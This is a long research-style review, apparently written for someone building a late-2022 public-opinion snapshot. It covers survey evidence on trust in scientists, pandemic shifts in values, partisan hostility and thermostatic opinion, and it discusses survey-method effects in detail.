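The partisan gap is older than the pandemic. In the 1970s, Republicans were slightly more likely than Democrats to have a great deal of confidence in the scientific community. *The Strange New Politics of Science*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, reports from General Social Survey data that Republicans were the more trusting party until about 2000 and had become the less trusting one by around 2008.

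In *Continuity and Change in Trust in Scientists in the United States*, Schulman, Druckman and colleagues (2025) explain how the partisan gap in trust could have grown with few people changing their minds. They find that women, Black Americans, rural and religious people, people without degrees, and the lower and working classes have expressed less trust than others for fifty years. Over that period, some of these groups, especially religious people and those without degrees, moved towards the Republican party, while graduates moved towards the Democrats. These shifts changed each party's average level of trust. Harvard Kennedy School says in a summary of the research that the gap grew "largely" for this reason.

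This explanation is persuasive over several decades, but it cannot explain much of what happened between 2020 and 2022. People who switch parties but keep their opinions don't change the national total. That total fell by ten points in twenty months, so many people must have answered differently than they would have before. Education alone cannot account for the present partisan gap either. In Pew's 2025 survey, 70% of Republican graduates had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists, compared with 86% of Democrats without a degree. Re-sorting may still contribute to that difference, because graduates who distrust scientists may be the most likely to have stayed Republican.

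There is also some evidence that trust changed within the groups themselves. *The widening political divide over science*, a preprint that follows the GSS to 2024, finds falling confidence among conservatives, Republicans and people who regularly attend religious services. Regular worshippers are one of the groups whose lower trust is supposed to be constant. Both findings can be true if religious people were always less trusting and recently became even less trusting, but then the pandemic years need their own explanation. Pearson reports two possible explanations. Gordon Gauchat, a sociologist, blames politicians who have cast academics as an arrogant elite since the mid-1990s. Jamieson suggests that people often object to the regulations that follow from a scientific finding rather than to the science, which would fit a period of mask rules and lockdowns.

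When people switch parties, a snapshot's record of what Republicans think of scientists can go out of date even if nobody changes their opinion. A builder who wants to keep answers by party should also store respondents' religion and education, so that later users can tell a change in views from a change in the party's membership.

### Scientists outside the United States

The largest international study of trust in scientists took place close to the snapshot's date. Cologna, Mede and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*, surveyed 71,922 people online between November 2022 and August 2023. They asked twelve questions about scientists' competence, integrity, benevolence and openness, and combined the answers into a score from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). The average was 3.62, and no country's overall score was low. People rated scientists'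 competence highest, at 4.02, and their openness to other views lowest, at 3.33.

The 2022–23 study had no earlier wave, so it cannot show whether the pandemic changed trust, however many people it surveyed. The score of 3.62 might have fallen from 3.9, risen from 3.4, or stayed the same for twenty years. Older surveys do not provide a baseline, because they used different questions and scales.

Most of the fieldwork period falls after 30 November 2022, so a strict cutoff at that date would exclude most of the data. Cologna and colleagues' tests show that the twelve questions group together in the same way across countries, but they don't show that people everywhere use the scale alike. A gap of a few tenths between two countries may therefore reflect how readily people there choose the top of the scale. The study is more useful for comparisons within a country. It found no credible link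 between trust in scientists and left–right political position in 41 of the 68 countries, and people on the right were more trusting in some Eastern European, Southeast Asian and African countries, so the American pattern is not a safe guide to the rest of the world.

Repeated surveys mostly show that trust in scientists rose early in the pandemic and then fell back. The Wellcome Global Monitor, funded by a British health research foundation, covered 113 countries between August 2020 and February 2021. The share of people who trusted scientists "a lot" had risen by nine points since 2018, to 43%, although Wellcome's regional figures show trust falling somewhat in Sub-Saharan Africa and in the region that covers Russia, the Caucasus and Central Asia. The polling company Ipsos had asked about trust in professions in 22 countries four times since 2018. By June 2022, according to Ipsos' *Doctors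 and scientists are seen as the world's most trustworthy professions*, trust in scientists had dropped four points from its 2021 high, returning to its pre-pandemic level.

Surveys of trust in science in Britain seem to disagree. *Britain talks trust in science* (Herrick, Tryl and Henderson, 2026) reports that 34% of Britons trust science "a lot", compared with 63% in 2020. Pearson repeats this as a drop, but the 2020 figure comes from Wellcome's survey, which telephoned 1,000 people on landlines and included Northern Ireland, so part of the difference may be due to survey method. The 2020 figure was also unusually high. Times Higher Education reports that British trust in science rose by ten points between 2018 and 2020, which implies about 53% before the pandemic. At least a third of the apparent fall would then be a reversal of that rise.

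Ipsos' *Public Attitudes to Science 2025* (2026) found that 69% of UK adults in 2025 trusted scientists working for government to follow rules and regulations, down from 76% in 2019. For scientists in private companies, the figure fell from 57% to 48%. Between the two surveys, Ipsos replaced interviews at home with a mainly online questionnaire, and it advises caution about sudden changes that have no other explanation. There was no survey round between 2019 and 2025, so these results can't show whether the fall had happened by November 2022.

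The longest British series looks more encouraging. In Ipsos' *Veracity Index 2025* (2025), a yearly phone poll about who can be trusted to tell the truth, 81% trusted scientists, 18 points more than in 1997. People may well trust scientists to tell the truth while doubting that they follow the rules.

### The lockdown rally and trust in government

Political scientists call a burst of support for leaders in a crisis a "rally round the flag", and there are signs of one in 2020. Science|Business, a news service on research policy, notes that Wellcome's survey found higher trust in national governments as well as in scientists, journalists, doctors and charities. But because the survey was taken in 2018 and not again until late 2020 or early 2021, it cannot show when the rise began or whether it had already peaked.

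Pew's April 2020 survey, taken during the first American lockdowns, found no rally for politicians. Confidence in elected officials was 36%, the same as in January 2019. The question covers officials of both parties and at every level, so a rise for state governors could have hidden a fall for Congress or the president. Confidence in leaders closer to home rose by about six points, but at least half of that gain was gone by November 2020. Confidence in public school principals rose from 77% to 83%, then fell to 75%, while confidence in religious leaders rose from 57% to 63%, then fell to 60%.

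Confidence in elected officials then dropped to 24% in December 2021. It was 28% in September 2022, about 25% in 2023, 33% in 2024 and 27% in 2025. These figures are weak evidence of a lasting effect from the pandemic or any other single event, because confidence was similarly low and also changed quickly before the pandemic. It was 27% in 2016 and 25% in early 2018, then rose twelve points to 37% by the end of that year.

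In Britain, Ipsos found that 15% of people trusted politicians to tell the truth in 2020, 19% in 2021 and 12% in 2022. Because the poll is annual, it could have missed a rise that began in March 2020 and ended by the autumn. Trust in government ministers also fell, from 19% in 2021 to 16% in 2022, according to Ipsos' *Veracity Index 2022* (2022).

Ipsos conducted that last poll, the final British one before ChatGPT's release, between 19 October and 1 November 2022, two and a half years after the first lockdown. Liz Truss announced her resignation as prime minister on 20 October, and Rishi Sunak replaced her on 25 October. The low trust in politicians recorded in the poll may therefore reflect the collapse of Truss's government more than the pandemic.

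Trust in politicians as a group did not recover in later readings, and was 9% in both 2023 and 2025. Trust in ministers fell to a record low of 10% in 2023, then was 15% in 2024 and 14% in 2025. It has ranged from 10% to 25% since 1983, when it was 16%, the same as in 2022. Trust in civil servants, by contrast, rose from 25% in 1983 to 65% in 2019, then fell to 60% in 2020, 56% in 2022 and 52% in 2025. The first five points of that fall coincided with Ipsos's move from home interviews to the phone, so the change in method may explain some of the fall, but it can't explain the decline after 2020.

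### What a late-2022 snapshot would record

The table classifies each item by what happened before and after the date.

| Item | Late 2022 | Earlier | 2025 | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, at least fair confidence in scientists | 77% | 76% (2016), 86% (2019) | 77% | Step down from 2019, though not from 2016 |
| Republicans, same measure | 63% | 82% (2019) | 65% | Step |
| Democrats, great deal of confidence in scientists | 41% | 43% (2019), 55% (2020) | 44% | Pulse, over by December 2021 |
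| Confidence in US elected officials | 28% | 27% (2016), 36% (2019 and 2020) | 27% | Unclear, as the figure also swung before the pandemic |
| British trust in politicians | 12% | 15% (2020), 19% (2021) | 9% | Short pulse in 2021, then a lasting fall |
| British trust in civil servants | 56% | 65% (2019) | 52% | Continuing fall, partly perhaps a mode effect |

The sharp drop in the GSS's "great deal" figure is probably also a lasting step down, because strong confidence in Pew's series was no higher in 2025 than in 2022. In early 2025, Undark suggested that the American dip might be temporary, citing Pew's rise from 23% to 26%. The next reading, 28%, completed a recovery from 2023 but was still seven points below the January 2019 level.

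Ipsos's 22-country average had already returned to its earlier level by June 2022, so the snapshot would not show that temporary change. The 68-country score can't be assessed in the same way until someone repeats the survey.

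## Whether the pandemic changed basic values

The fall in trust does not show whether the pandemic also changed basic values. Two hypotheses from the political scientist Ronald Inglehart suggest different answers. His scarcity hypothesis is that people give more weight to freedom and equality when survival seems assured, and turn to tradition, religion and authority when it doesn't. His socialization hypothesis is that people form their values before adulthood and change them little afterwards, so a society's values shift mainly as younger generations replace older ones. The "settled dispositions" model in sociology is similar.

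If insecurity changes values quickly, the public should have become more traditional within months of the outbreak, whereas fixed adult values should have barely moved. Korsunava, Sokolov and Welzel, in *Shifts in Emancipative Values during Times of Crises*, describe a compromise called the "baseline stability theorem", which predicts that a crisis moves adults' values slightly from a baseline set in youth, and that they then return to it. A large or lasting change among adults would count against the theorem.

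### Two ways to measure a basic value

Researchers tested these predictions with two kinds of questionnaire. One kind, which draws on the WVS, measures "emancipative" values (support for freedom of choice and equal opportunities) and "secular" values (independence from religion, nation, family and other traditional authorities). Researchers infer these values from opinions on specific issues, such as whether homosexuality, abortion and divorce are justifiable or whether education matters more for boys.

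The other kind comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz and asks about general goals. Vecchione (2022), in *Basic personal values in the midst of the COVID-19 pandemic in Italy*, used a version in which people read short portraits, such as one of a woman who wants a strong state that can defend its citizens, and rate how much she resembles them. Schwartz groups the answers into four broad values:

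- **Conservation:** security, conformity and tradition.
- **Openness to change:** independence, stimulation and pleasure.
- **Self-transcendence:** care for other people and for nature.
- **Self-enhancement:** achievement and power.

Schwartz's scale comes closer to measuring basic values than the emancipative scale, which is built largely from attitudes. Someone who has just lost a job may find abortion easier to justify without valuing freedom any more than before. Events can also affect answers to Schwartz's questions. People asked about following rules may have thought of traffic lights in 2019 and face masks in 2020.

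### A large fall in Japan and hardly any in Russia

The strongest support for the scarcity hypothesis comes from Japan. In *Values in Crisis*, Akaliyski, Taniguchi and colleagues (2023) compared the WVS of September 2019, which 1,353 people answered by mail, with two online surveys of 3,000 people each, from May 2020 and April 2021. The online surveys were part of an international programme of the same name on the social effects of the pandemic.

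On scales from 0 to 100, emancipative values fell by about 7 points and secular values by about 6 between September 2019 and May 2020. Respect for authority rose by 16 points and the importance of religion by 15, while acceptance of homosexuality fell by 12. Akaliyski and colleagues note that changes of this size usually take a decade or longer. Both overall scores were still about as low in April 2021, though acceptance of homosexuality and divorce had recovered slightly. Contrary to the general pattern, acceptance of abortion rose and national pride fell.

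One mail survey followed by two online surveys with similar, lower scores could indicate a sudden, lasting drop, but the switch from mail to online could produce the same figures. Akaliyski and colleagues tried to rule out differences between the samples. They used nine characteristics, including age, education, prefecture and past attendance at religious services, to estimate each respondent's probability of being in the mail survey rather than the online one. They then used these probabilities to weight the samples so that they matched on all nine characteristics, and adjusted for the same characteristics again when they calculated the change. Matching on religious attendance is a strength that the GSS's weights lacked.

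Weighting makes the respondents comparable, but it can't show how the same person would have answered on paper and on a screen. It also can't supply answers from people aged 70 or older, whom the online surveys did not reach. Akaliyski and colleagues reply that earlier research found similar results from paper and online values questionnaires. They add that their online respondents were younger and less often married than the mail respondents, so any remaining difference between the samples should have made the online answers look less traditional.

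They also ran two checks that depend less on the switch to the web. Values fell further in prefectures with more infections per person, which the switch alone would not explain. But these estimates are imprecise, and many of the worst-hit prefectures were big urban areas, where online respondents may differ from those elsewhere. Within the online surveys, people who were more distressed gave more traditional answers to most questions. That comparison involves no change of method, but distressed people may already have held different values before the pandemic. The checks make some real change in Japan likely but don't establish that it was as large as 7 points.

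The same programme found almost no change in Russia. Korsunava and colleagues analysed three online survey waves, from June 2020, April–May 2021 and November–December 2021, and 737 people took part in all three. On a scale from 0 to 1, acceptance of homosexuality, abortion and divorce rose from 0.46 to 0.48, and support for gender equality slipped from 0.62 to 0.61. Most of this change came from two questions closely connected with life in the pandemic. Acceptance of abortion rose from 0.46 to 0.51, and support for women's equal right to scarce jobs fell from 0.68 to 0.66. Only about 2% of the panel changed considerably on each of the two scales.

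The Russian panel began months into the pandemic, so it could have missed an early decline. Korsunava and colleagues checked this against a 2018 survey that recruited from the same online pool, and its averages were nearly identical to those of June 2020. They rejected the 2017 Russian WVS as a baseline because it sampled a different population and because Russians tend to give more emancipative answers online. The Japanese team had no matching online survey from before the pandemic, so they had to use the WVS.

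This difference in baselines may explain much of the disagreement, though it does not show that the Japanese fall was an artefact. If Japanese people also gave more emancipative answers online, the switch would have hidden part of a real fall. But Korsunava and colleagues suggest that Russians may have answered differently online because they felt less pressure to give respectable answers. A mail questionnaire may already remove much of that pressure, so the Russian result is a poor guide to the size, or even the direction, of a mode effect in Japan.

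The severity of the epidemic does not explain the difference. Japan had reported 744 deaths by mid-May 2020, whereas estimates for Russia reach almost 1.3 million excess deaths by September 2023. Akaliyski and colleagues suggest that fear matters more than infection, and that people in East Asia were especially frightened. The difference could then be consistent with the scarcity hypothesis, but only if researchers measure fear separately rather than inferring it from the change in values it is supposed to explain.

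### What happened to the same people

Panels avoid the problem of comparing different samples. *Stability or change of public opinion and values during the coronavirus crisis?* (Reeskens, Muis and colleagues, 2020) followed 1,281 Dutch people who answered the European Values Study online between September 2017 and January 2018 and were surveyed online again in May 2020.

For each of 23 measures, Reeskens and colleagues examined whether people kept their positions relative to one another and whether the average moved. They assessed the first with Kendall's tau-b, a correlation based on rank order. It is close to 1 if people who scored higher than others in 2017 still did so in 2020, and close to 0 if the 2017 order does not help predict the 2020 order.

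How often people prayed had the highest tau-b, at 0.80, followed by left-right political position, at 0.68. Tau-b here measures how well people kept their rank order over time. Neither average changed significantly. Trust in parliament and government had a tau-b of 0.56, but its average rose clearly, as did trust in schools and health care. Many people had moved up together while roughly keeping their order, as one would expect from a period effect. A builder should therefore be careful with claims that values are "stable", because people can keep their order while the average changes, and a snapshot fixes the average at one point in time.

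The Dutch answers only partly fit the scarcity hypothesis. More people favoured a strong leader or decisions by experts, and fewer put free speech and a say in government ahead of order and stable prices. But support for women working full-time rose, and prejudice against immigrants fell. Akaliyski and colleagues object that the first interviews took place more than two years before the outbreak, so earlier growth in liberal views could have hidden a fall in 2020. The gap also weakens the evidence for the changes that fit the hypothesis, because some may have begun before the pandemic.

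An Australian panel has a better baseline because it includes measurements from each of the three years before the pandemic. *Changes in Personal Values in Pandemic Times* (Daniel, Bardi and colleagues, 2022) reports that all four of Schwartz's value groups were stable over those years. By April 2020, with 2,321 respondents, conservation had become more important and openness to change less important. By November and December, with 1,442 respondents, openness had recovered, but self-transcendence had fallen. The changes were larger among people who worried about the pandemic.

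The recovery was incomplete. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, the researchers explain that conservation did not return to its earlier level. Openness recovered as a whole, but pleasure and enjoyment remained less important than before, while independence and intellectual pursuits became more important. The panel's results stop in late 2020, two years before the snapshot date.

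Some changes were much shorter-lived. Vecchione describes a Polish study that measured values nine months before the first lockdown, two weeks into it and two weeks after that. The importance people gave to security rose and then largely fell back within two weeks, while the importance they gave to obeying rules remained higher. A survey could therefore have recorded or missed the rise in the importance of security depending on the week of the interviews.

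The values of Vecchione's own panel of 187 Italians showed no average change between July 2020, when infections were low, and November, at the height of the second wave. Average conservation was 4.04 and then 4.05 on a six-point scale. The panel had no measurement from before the pandemic, so it can't rule out a change in the spring that had persisted. It was also small and unrepresentative, with an average age of 33 and 71% women. However, the 44 people whose finances had worsened became more attached to conservation than the others did. A flat national average may therefore hide changes in the groups that a crisis hurts most.

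### Why the results disagree

The table compares the designs.

| Place | Type of scale | Baseline before the pandemic | Respondents | Last measurement | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Emancipative and secular | September 2019, by mail | National samples, mostly different people | April 2021 | Large fall that lasted |
| Russia | Emancipative | Separate online survey in 2018 | Online volunteers, 737 in all waves | December 2021 | Hardly any change |
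| Netherlands | Mixed values and attitudes | 2017–18 | Same 1,281 people | May 2020 | Religion stable, trust up |
| Australia | Schwartz | Yearly, 2017–2019 | Same people, with dropouts | December 2020 | Conservation up, openness down and then back |
| Italy | Schwartz | None | Same 187 people | November 2020 | No average change |
| 43 countries | Mostly WVS questions | April–December 2019 | Different people, mostly students | Mid-2020 | Broad values stable |

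The last row is the widest comparison, covering 29,761 people in 55 cities. The researchers asked the same questions of one group in 2019 and another in the first months of the pandemic. They expected collectivism, duty and traditionalism to rise, but none of the three changed significantly. Views directly connected with disease did change. On a scale from 0 to 1, the perception of disease as a threat to society rose from 0.54 to 0.70, and disapproval of spitting rose from 0.62 to 0.66.

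Like the Japanese study, this one had a baseline from just before the outbreak, so the length of the gap can't explain why the results differ. Its sample is a weakness, because three-quarters of the respondents were students and the average age was 25. But the socialization hypothesis implies that young people's values are the easiest to change, so a shift should have been easier to find in this sample. A more serious limitation is that the researchers compared national averages for collectivism, duty and traditionalism across only 43 countries, so they could have missed small changes.

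A late baseline can reverse the apparent direction of change. Akaliyski and colleagues discuss a 24-country study that found a stronger emphasis on freedom during the pandemic. Its first interviews ran from late January to March 2020, when people were already alarmed, so the increase may have been a recovery from an initial shock. Dropouts also reduced the sample from about 1,000 people per country in the first round to an average of 365 in the second.

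The two studies also used different scales. The Japanese fall was largest on questions about authority and religion, which the Russian analysis left out because it covered only sexual and reproductive freedom and gender equality. The findings therefore conflict less than the two teams' conclusions do. They do conflict on homosexuality, whose acceptance fell by 12 points in Japan and did not change in Russia.

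### What remained by 2022

For a snapshot dated November 2022, the most direct evidence comes from Germany. *Life values in different age groups before and after global health crisis* (Muschalla and Brähler, 2024) compared representative samples of 2,412 people in 2018 and 2,499 in 2022, using a short form of Schwartz's questionnaire. For every value, the survey year accounted for less than 0.4% of the variation in people's answers. Because the samples were similar in size, this means the averages differed by at most about an eighth of a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. Age group accounted for up to 11% of the variation.

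The small German changes did not follow the scarcity hypothesis either. Pleasure and independence became slightly more important, while achievement and benevolence (care for people close to oneself) became slightly less so. Most of these changes continued an older trend. *Trends in Value Priorities across Western Europe*, an analysis of more than 240,000 European Social Survey interviews in 12 countries, found that between 2002 and 2020 pleasure and independence gradually became more important, while achievement, security and conformity became less so. Only the German fall in benevolence went against the trend. Muschalla and Brähler had data from only two dates, so they could not detect a temporary change between them, but one that had ended by 2022 would not affect the snapshot.

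The Russian surveys also continued into 2022. *Basic human values during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Korsunava, 2025) analysed four waves with Schwartz's scale and concluded that the changes were short-lived and people's values generally stable. Conformity fell slightly at the start, although the scarcity hypothesis predicts a rise, and then fluctuated. By the end, people valued pleasure more and care for others less. Russia was at war for most of 2022, so the pandemic may not have caused the late changes.

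Evidence from an earlier shock supports the idea that such changes are temporary. *Exploring shifts in values among urban Senegalese* describes research on Finnish adolescents, who valued security more after the attacks of 11 September 2001 but soon returned to their earlier level. In Slovenia, Potocan and Nedelko (2023) found that students' values moved back towards their pre-pandemic levels after the lockdown, though their study, *How personal values follow the societal lockdown due to COVID-19*, included only 85 people.

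It is still unclear whether values in Japan recovered after the pandemic eased. Akaliyski and colleagues could not tell whether they would, and proposed checking with the eighth wave of the WVS, which they expected around 2024–2026. A builder who uses that wave should check whether people answered online, because another online survey could not distinguish a lasting change in values from an effect of the survey method.

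### How much risk this poses to a snapshot

The pandemic poses a much smaller risk to a snapshot of basic values than to one of attitudes, at least when the values are measured with Schwartz's questions. The German averages for 2022 were close to those of 2018, whereas American Republicans' confidence in scientists fell sharply and stayed down. The difference is less clear for the emancipative and secular scales. Japan's fall of 6 or 7 points on a 100-point scale is almost as large as the national fall in Americans' confidence in scientists, which was equivalent to about 8 points. The Russian changes were equivalent to about 2 points or less.

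A builder should store the separate answers behind an emancipative score as well as the total. In Russia, a small rise in acceptance of abortion and a small fall in support for women's right to jobs would partly cancel out in a combined score. In Japan, rising respect for authority and falling national pride moved the secular score in opposite directions.

Averages for particular groups need more caution than national ones, because people who were worried or had lost income changed more than others. For Japan, the joint EVS/WVS file contains only the answers from September 2019. A snapshot based on it would not reflect the pandemic's influence, but if the later fall was real and lasted, it would make the Japanese public of November 2022 look less traditional than it was.

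## Hostility between parties and the effect of who governs

A snapshot from November 2022 would record a divided American public. In the longest series of surveys, hostility between Democrats and Republicans grew for decades before 2022 and has not clearly fallen since. This does not support the common assumption that hostility peaked around 2020–2022, which would let a builder treat it as a temporary excess and correct for it. A more serious difficulty is that many answers change when the presidency changes hands, including answers to questions that mention no party.

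### The party thermometer

Political scientists measure this hostility as affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people rate their own party and how warmly they rate the opposing one. The American National Election Studies (ANES) asks for these ratings on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100, where above 50 is warm, below 50 is cold, and 50 is neutral. Someone who gives their own party 75 and the other party 20 has a gap of 55.

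Among people who answered an interviewer, the average rating of the opposing party fell from 48 in 1978 to 31 in 2016 and 26 in 2024, according to Good Authority's *Americans’ views of the opposite party have declined even further* (2025). The average rating of people's own party was almost the same in 1978 (70.7) and 2024 (70.1), according to the University of Arizona's *Party Attitudes*, which combines all interview methods. The gap between the two ratings has therefore widened because people like the other party less.

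The series is weakest around the snapshot's date. The ANES thermometer has no reading for 2022, and the pandemic ruled out in-person interviews in 2020. People who fill in the questionnaire themselves rate the opposing party 6–8 points lower than people who talk to an interviewer. Tyler and Iyengar (2023), in *Testing the Robustness of the ANES Feeling Thermometer Indicators of Affective Polarization*, calculated a gap of 51 points in 2020 with all methods combined. The Arizona figures for 2024 give 49.5. In-person interviews resumed in 2024 and would have lowered the combined figure even if nobody's feelings had changed, so the drop is not enough to conclude that hostility peaked in 2020.

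### How much of the rise comes from the survey

Tyler and Iyengar tested whether the design of the ANES exaggerates polarization, for example because a long political survey might attract strong partisans. The ANES does contain a larger share of them than the GSS, which asks much less about politics. But when Tyler and Iyengar recalculated the averages using the GSS's share, the gap still grew by 29.3 points between 1978 and 2020, compared with 30.9 without the adjustment.

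The ANES might also attract the most hostile people within each group. As a check, 1,164 people from the GSS panel answered the ANES questionnaire after the 2020 election. Ratings of the presidential candidates were similar across the two samples, both among strong partisans and among people with weaker loyalties. The comparison excludes people who refuse both surveys, who may care less about politics than those who took part.

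Answering dozens of political questions before the thermometer could also put people in a partisan mood, but an experiment found that political questions did not increase the gap between party ratings. In May 2022 Tyler and Iyengar randomly assigned 1,000 people to answer questions about politics or about phones, food and leisure, then asked both groups to rate the parties.

The interview method affected the measured gap, which was 7.9 points larger on the web than in person in 2012 and 8.8 points larger in 2016. To remove this effect, Tyler and Iyengar looked at 1,747 people who had answered on the web in both 2016 and 2020, whose average gap grew by 9.0 points. From these people they estimated that the gap among the in-person respondents of 2016 would have grown by 9.6 points. With the method held constant, polarization rose by 18.9 points between 1980 and 2020 rather than 27.1, so the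 move to the web accounts for about 30% of the apparent rise.

The same estimate gives a rough figure for the missing in-person interviews. The gap was 24 points in 1980, so a rise of 18.9 brings it to about 43 in 2020. For 2024, an own-party rating of 70 and an opposing-party rating of 26 give a gap of about 44. These figures come from different calculations, and the own-party rating includes web answers, so the one-point difference means little. They suggest that polarization had reached its 2024 level by the end of 2020 and stayed there. On this evidence, 2022 is part of a long trend that may have levelled off, and correcting for a temporary peak would remove polarization that was still present in 2024.

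### Hostility since 2022

Weekly surveys also show little change in hostility between the parties. The Polarization Research Lab, a group of political scientists, has surveyed about 1,000 people a week since September 2022. Holliday, Lelkes and Westwood (2024), in *Did the 2024 Election Change American Attitudes About Democracy?*, found no change in affective polarization across the November 2024 presidential election. Republicans became slightly warmer towards Democrats, but that change did not hold up among the 403 people who answered both before and after the vote.

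An earlier study by the same research group, closer to the snapshot's date, used 66,000 interviews from around the midterm elections of November 2022. Penn Almanac's *Political Polarization Between Americans Stays Consistent Before and After Elections* reports that hostility was high before, during and after the campaign. A builder who must use interviews from that autumn can therefore worry less about the campaign's effect on the party ratings.

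The most recent evidence is mixed. People distrusted the other party's supporters in their state more in spring 2026 than in autumn 2024, according to the Center for Communication and Civic Renewal's *How Americans' Views Have Changed Under Trump* (2026). Only 7% of Republicans trusted Democrats in their state, and 5% of Democrats trusted Republicans. But the gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other party can also shrink when they turn against their own. In an AP-NORC poll reported by Fox News (2026), 70% of Democrats viewed their party favourably, down from 85% in September 2024. That drop would lower measured polarization even if no Democrat thought better of Republicans. A builder should store both ratings as well as the difference.

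Low ratings do not by themselves show hatred. Good Authority points out that the thermometer measures only warmth and favourability, and that people who rate "the Democratic Party" may be thinking more of its leaders and activists than of their neighbours. Support for violence has not risen as ratings have fallen. In the Wisconsin center's surveys, 8% of respondents thought violence against political enemies was acceptable in autumn 2024, and 5% thought so in spring 2026.

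### Different paths in other democracies

The American trend is a poor guide to other countries. *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization*, by Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro, combined 149 surveys from twelve democracies over about four decades. Polarization grew fastest in the United States, by 5.6 points a decade on a 100-point scale. It grew more slowly in Switzerland, France, Denmark, Canada and New Zealand, and declined in Japan, Australia, Britain, Norway, Sweden and Germany. The United States stood out less after 2000, when polarization rose in every country studied except Britain and Germany.

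Some of these results depend on which people and elections researchers include. *Affective Polarization in Comparative and Longitudinal Perspective* (Garzia, Ferreira da Silva and Maye, 2023) analysed 191 election studies from 18 democracies. Among people who identified with a party, polarization tended to rise in 11 of the 17 countries with a measurable trend. Across the whole electorate, it rose clearly only in the United States and Germany. The German result conflicts with the decline that Boxell and colleagues found, but they looked only at party supporters in the former West Germany. For Britain, adding three earlier elections reversed the direction of the trend.

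The gap can also stay the same size while the feelings behind it change. For example, people might rate their own party 8 out of 10 and the others 4, then decades later rate them 6.5 and 2.5. The gap is 4 points both times, but at first most of it comes from liking one's own side, and later most of it comes from disliking the others. Garzia and Ferreira da Silva (2025), in *In-Party Love, Out-Party Hate, and Affective Polarization in Twelve Established Democracies*, found a shift in this direction in ten of twelve countries, using data from elections up to 2022.

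*Dynamics of sociopolitical polarization and effects of misperception-correcting information* reports that hostility between supporters of Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro eased after Brazil's presidential election of October 2022. Brazilian interviews from late November could therefore show less hostility than those from October, while American interviews from the same autumn apparently would not show such a change.

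### How hostility affects questions that name no party

Dropping every question about parties would not keep party hostility out of the snapshot, because people often answer other questions based on what their party's leaders say or which party the issue seems to belong to. The party gap in trust in scientists after 2020 and the split over the Supreme Court after Dobbs both appear in answers to questions that mention no party.

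It is hard to show that hostility causes such answers, because disagreement over policy may also cause hostility. Druckman, Klar and colleagues (2020), in *How Affective Polarization Shapes Americans’ Political Beliefs*, had an unusual chance to separate the two because they had measured people's hostility towards the other party in July 2019, before anyone had an opinion about COVID-19. In April 2020 they questioned 2,484 of the same people. They asked a random half to assess President Trump's response to the pandemic and the other half to assess the response of "the United States". The table shows their statistical model's predicted ratings, from 1 (worst) to 4 (best).

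| Group | Trump's response | The United States' response |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats, least hostile | 1.96 | 2.42 |
| Democrats, most hostile | 1.05 | 1.16 |
| Republicans, least hostile | 1.94 | 1.31 |
| Republicans, most hostile | 3.14 | 3.11 |

The least hostile people in both parties rated President Trump and the country differently. The most hostile people rated them almost identically, which suggests that they took the question about the country as one about Trump. On that question, which did not name him, the most hostile Republicans and Democrats were almost two points apart on a scale three points long.

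The hostility came first, so opinions about the pandemic cannot have caused it. But Druckman and colleagues randomly assigned the wording, not the hostility, and hostile people may also follow different news or hold stronger political views. The experiment is good evidence that hostile partisans treat neutral questions as partisan ones, but weaker evidence that reducing their hostility would change their answers.

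### Answers that change with the president

If people hear questions about the country as questions about its government, their answers should change when the other party takes over. The Wisconsin center's first survey ran just before the November 2024 election, when the Democrat Joe Biden was president, and its second ran in April and May 2025, after the Republican Donald Trump had returned to office.

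| Answer | Democrats, 2024 → 2025 | Republicans, 2024 → 2025 | All, 2024 → 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Things will get worse in this country | 35% → 84% | 56% → 26% | 46% → 55% |
| US democracy is getting weaker | 61% → 84% | 76% → 51% | 65% → 65% |
| Secret plots largely control our lives | 28% → 34% | 60% → 43% | 43% → 38% |
| Family finances are better than a year ago | 32% → 11% | 10% → 20% | 19% → 15% |
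| I feel happy | 59% → 44% | 52% → 58% | 53% → 50% |

On democracy, the overall figure stayed at 65% while the two parties swapped positions. Even personal happiness changed with the party holding the presidency, although some people may have answered to show support for their party, especially in a survey mainly about politics. Some of the changes may also be genuine, since a new government's policies can help one party's supporters and harm the other's. The respondents were online volunteers, and only about half of the first group returned for the second survey, so the exact figures are less reliable than the large swings.

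Election results can have the same effect within days. Holliday and colleagues found that before the 2024 vote, 13.8% of Republicans expected the outcome to reflect voters' wishes accurately. Afterwards, 63.2% thought it had. Among Democrats, the share fell from 28% to 20%.

In November 2022, Biden was president and the Democrats controlled both houses of Congress. A snapshot from that month would make Democrats look more optimistic, and Republicans more suspicious, than a snapshot of much the same people taken under a Republican president. A builder who stores answers by party should also record who was in power.

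### Opinion that moves against the government

Party cues draw supporters towards their own leaders. A separate process can push the public as a whole away from whatever the government is doing. Political scientists call this thermostatic opinion, because a thermostat turns the heating down when a room gets too warm and up when it gets too cold. Christopher Wlezien set out the idea in *The Public as Thermostat* (1995) with a short equation:

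$$R_t = P^*_t - P_t$$

$P^*_t$ is the amount of a policy that the public wants at time $t$, $P_t$ is the amount it gets, and $R_t$ is its demand for more. Suppose a woman wants the country to admit one million immigrants a year. She will ask for an increase when it admits 800,000 and for a decrease when it admits 1.5 million, even though her preferred number has not changed.

Many survey questions measure $R_t$, the demand for more or less, while a builder who wants lasting preferences needs $P^*_t$. For example, the polling company Gallup first asked in 1965 whether immigration should be "kept at its present level, increased or decreased". Gallup's *June Wave 1* (2026) gives the full series, and the table shows the readings since 2020. The last column comes from a separate question about whether immigration is good or bad for the country.

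| Survey | President | Increase | Keep at present level | Decrease | Immigration is a good thing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May–June 2020 | Trump | 34% | 36% | 28% | 77% |
| June–July 2021 | Biden | 33% | 35% | 31% | 75% |
| July 2022 | Biden | 27% | 31% | 38% | 70% |
| June 2023 | Biden | 26% | 31% | 41% | 68% |
| June 2024 | Biden | 16% | 25% | 55% | 64% |
| June 2025 | Trump | 26% | 38% | 30% | 79% |
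| June 2026 | Trump | 31% | 35% | 29% | 73% |

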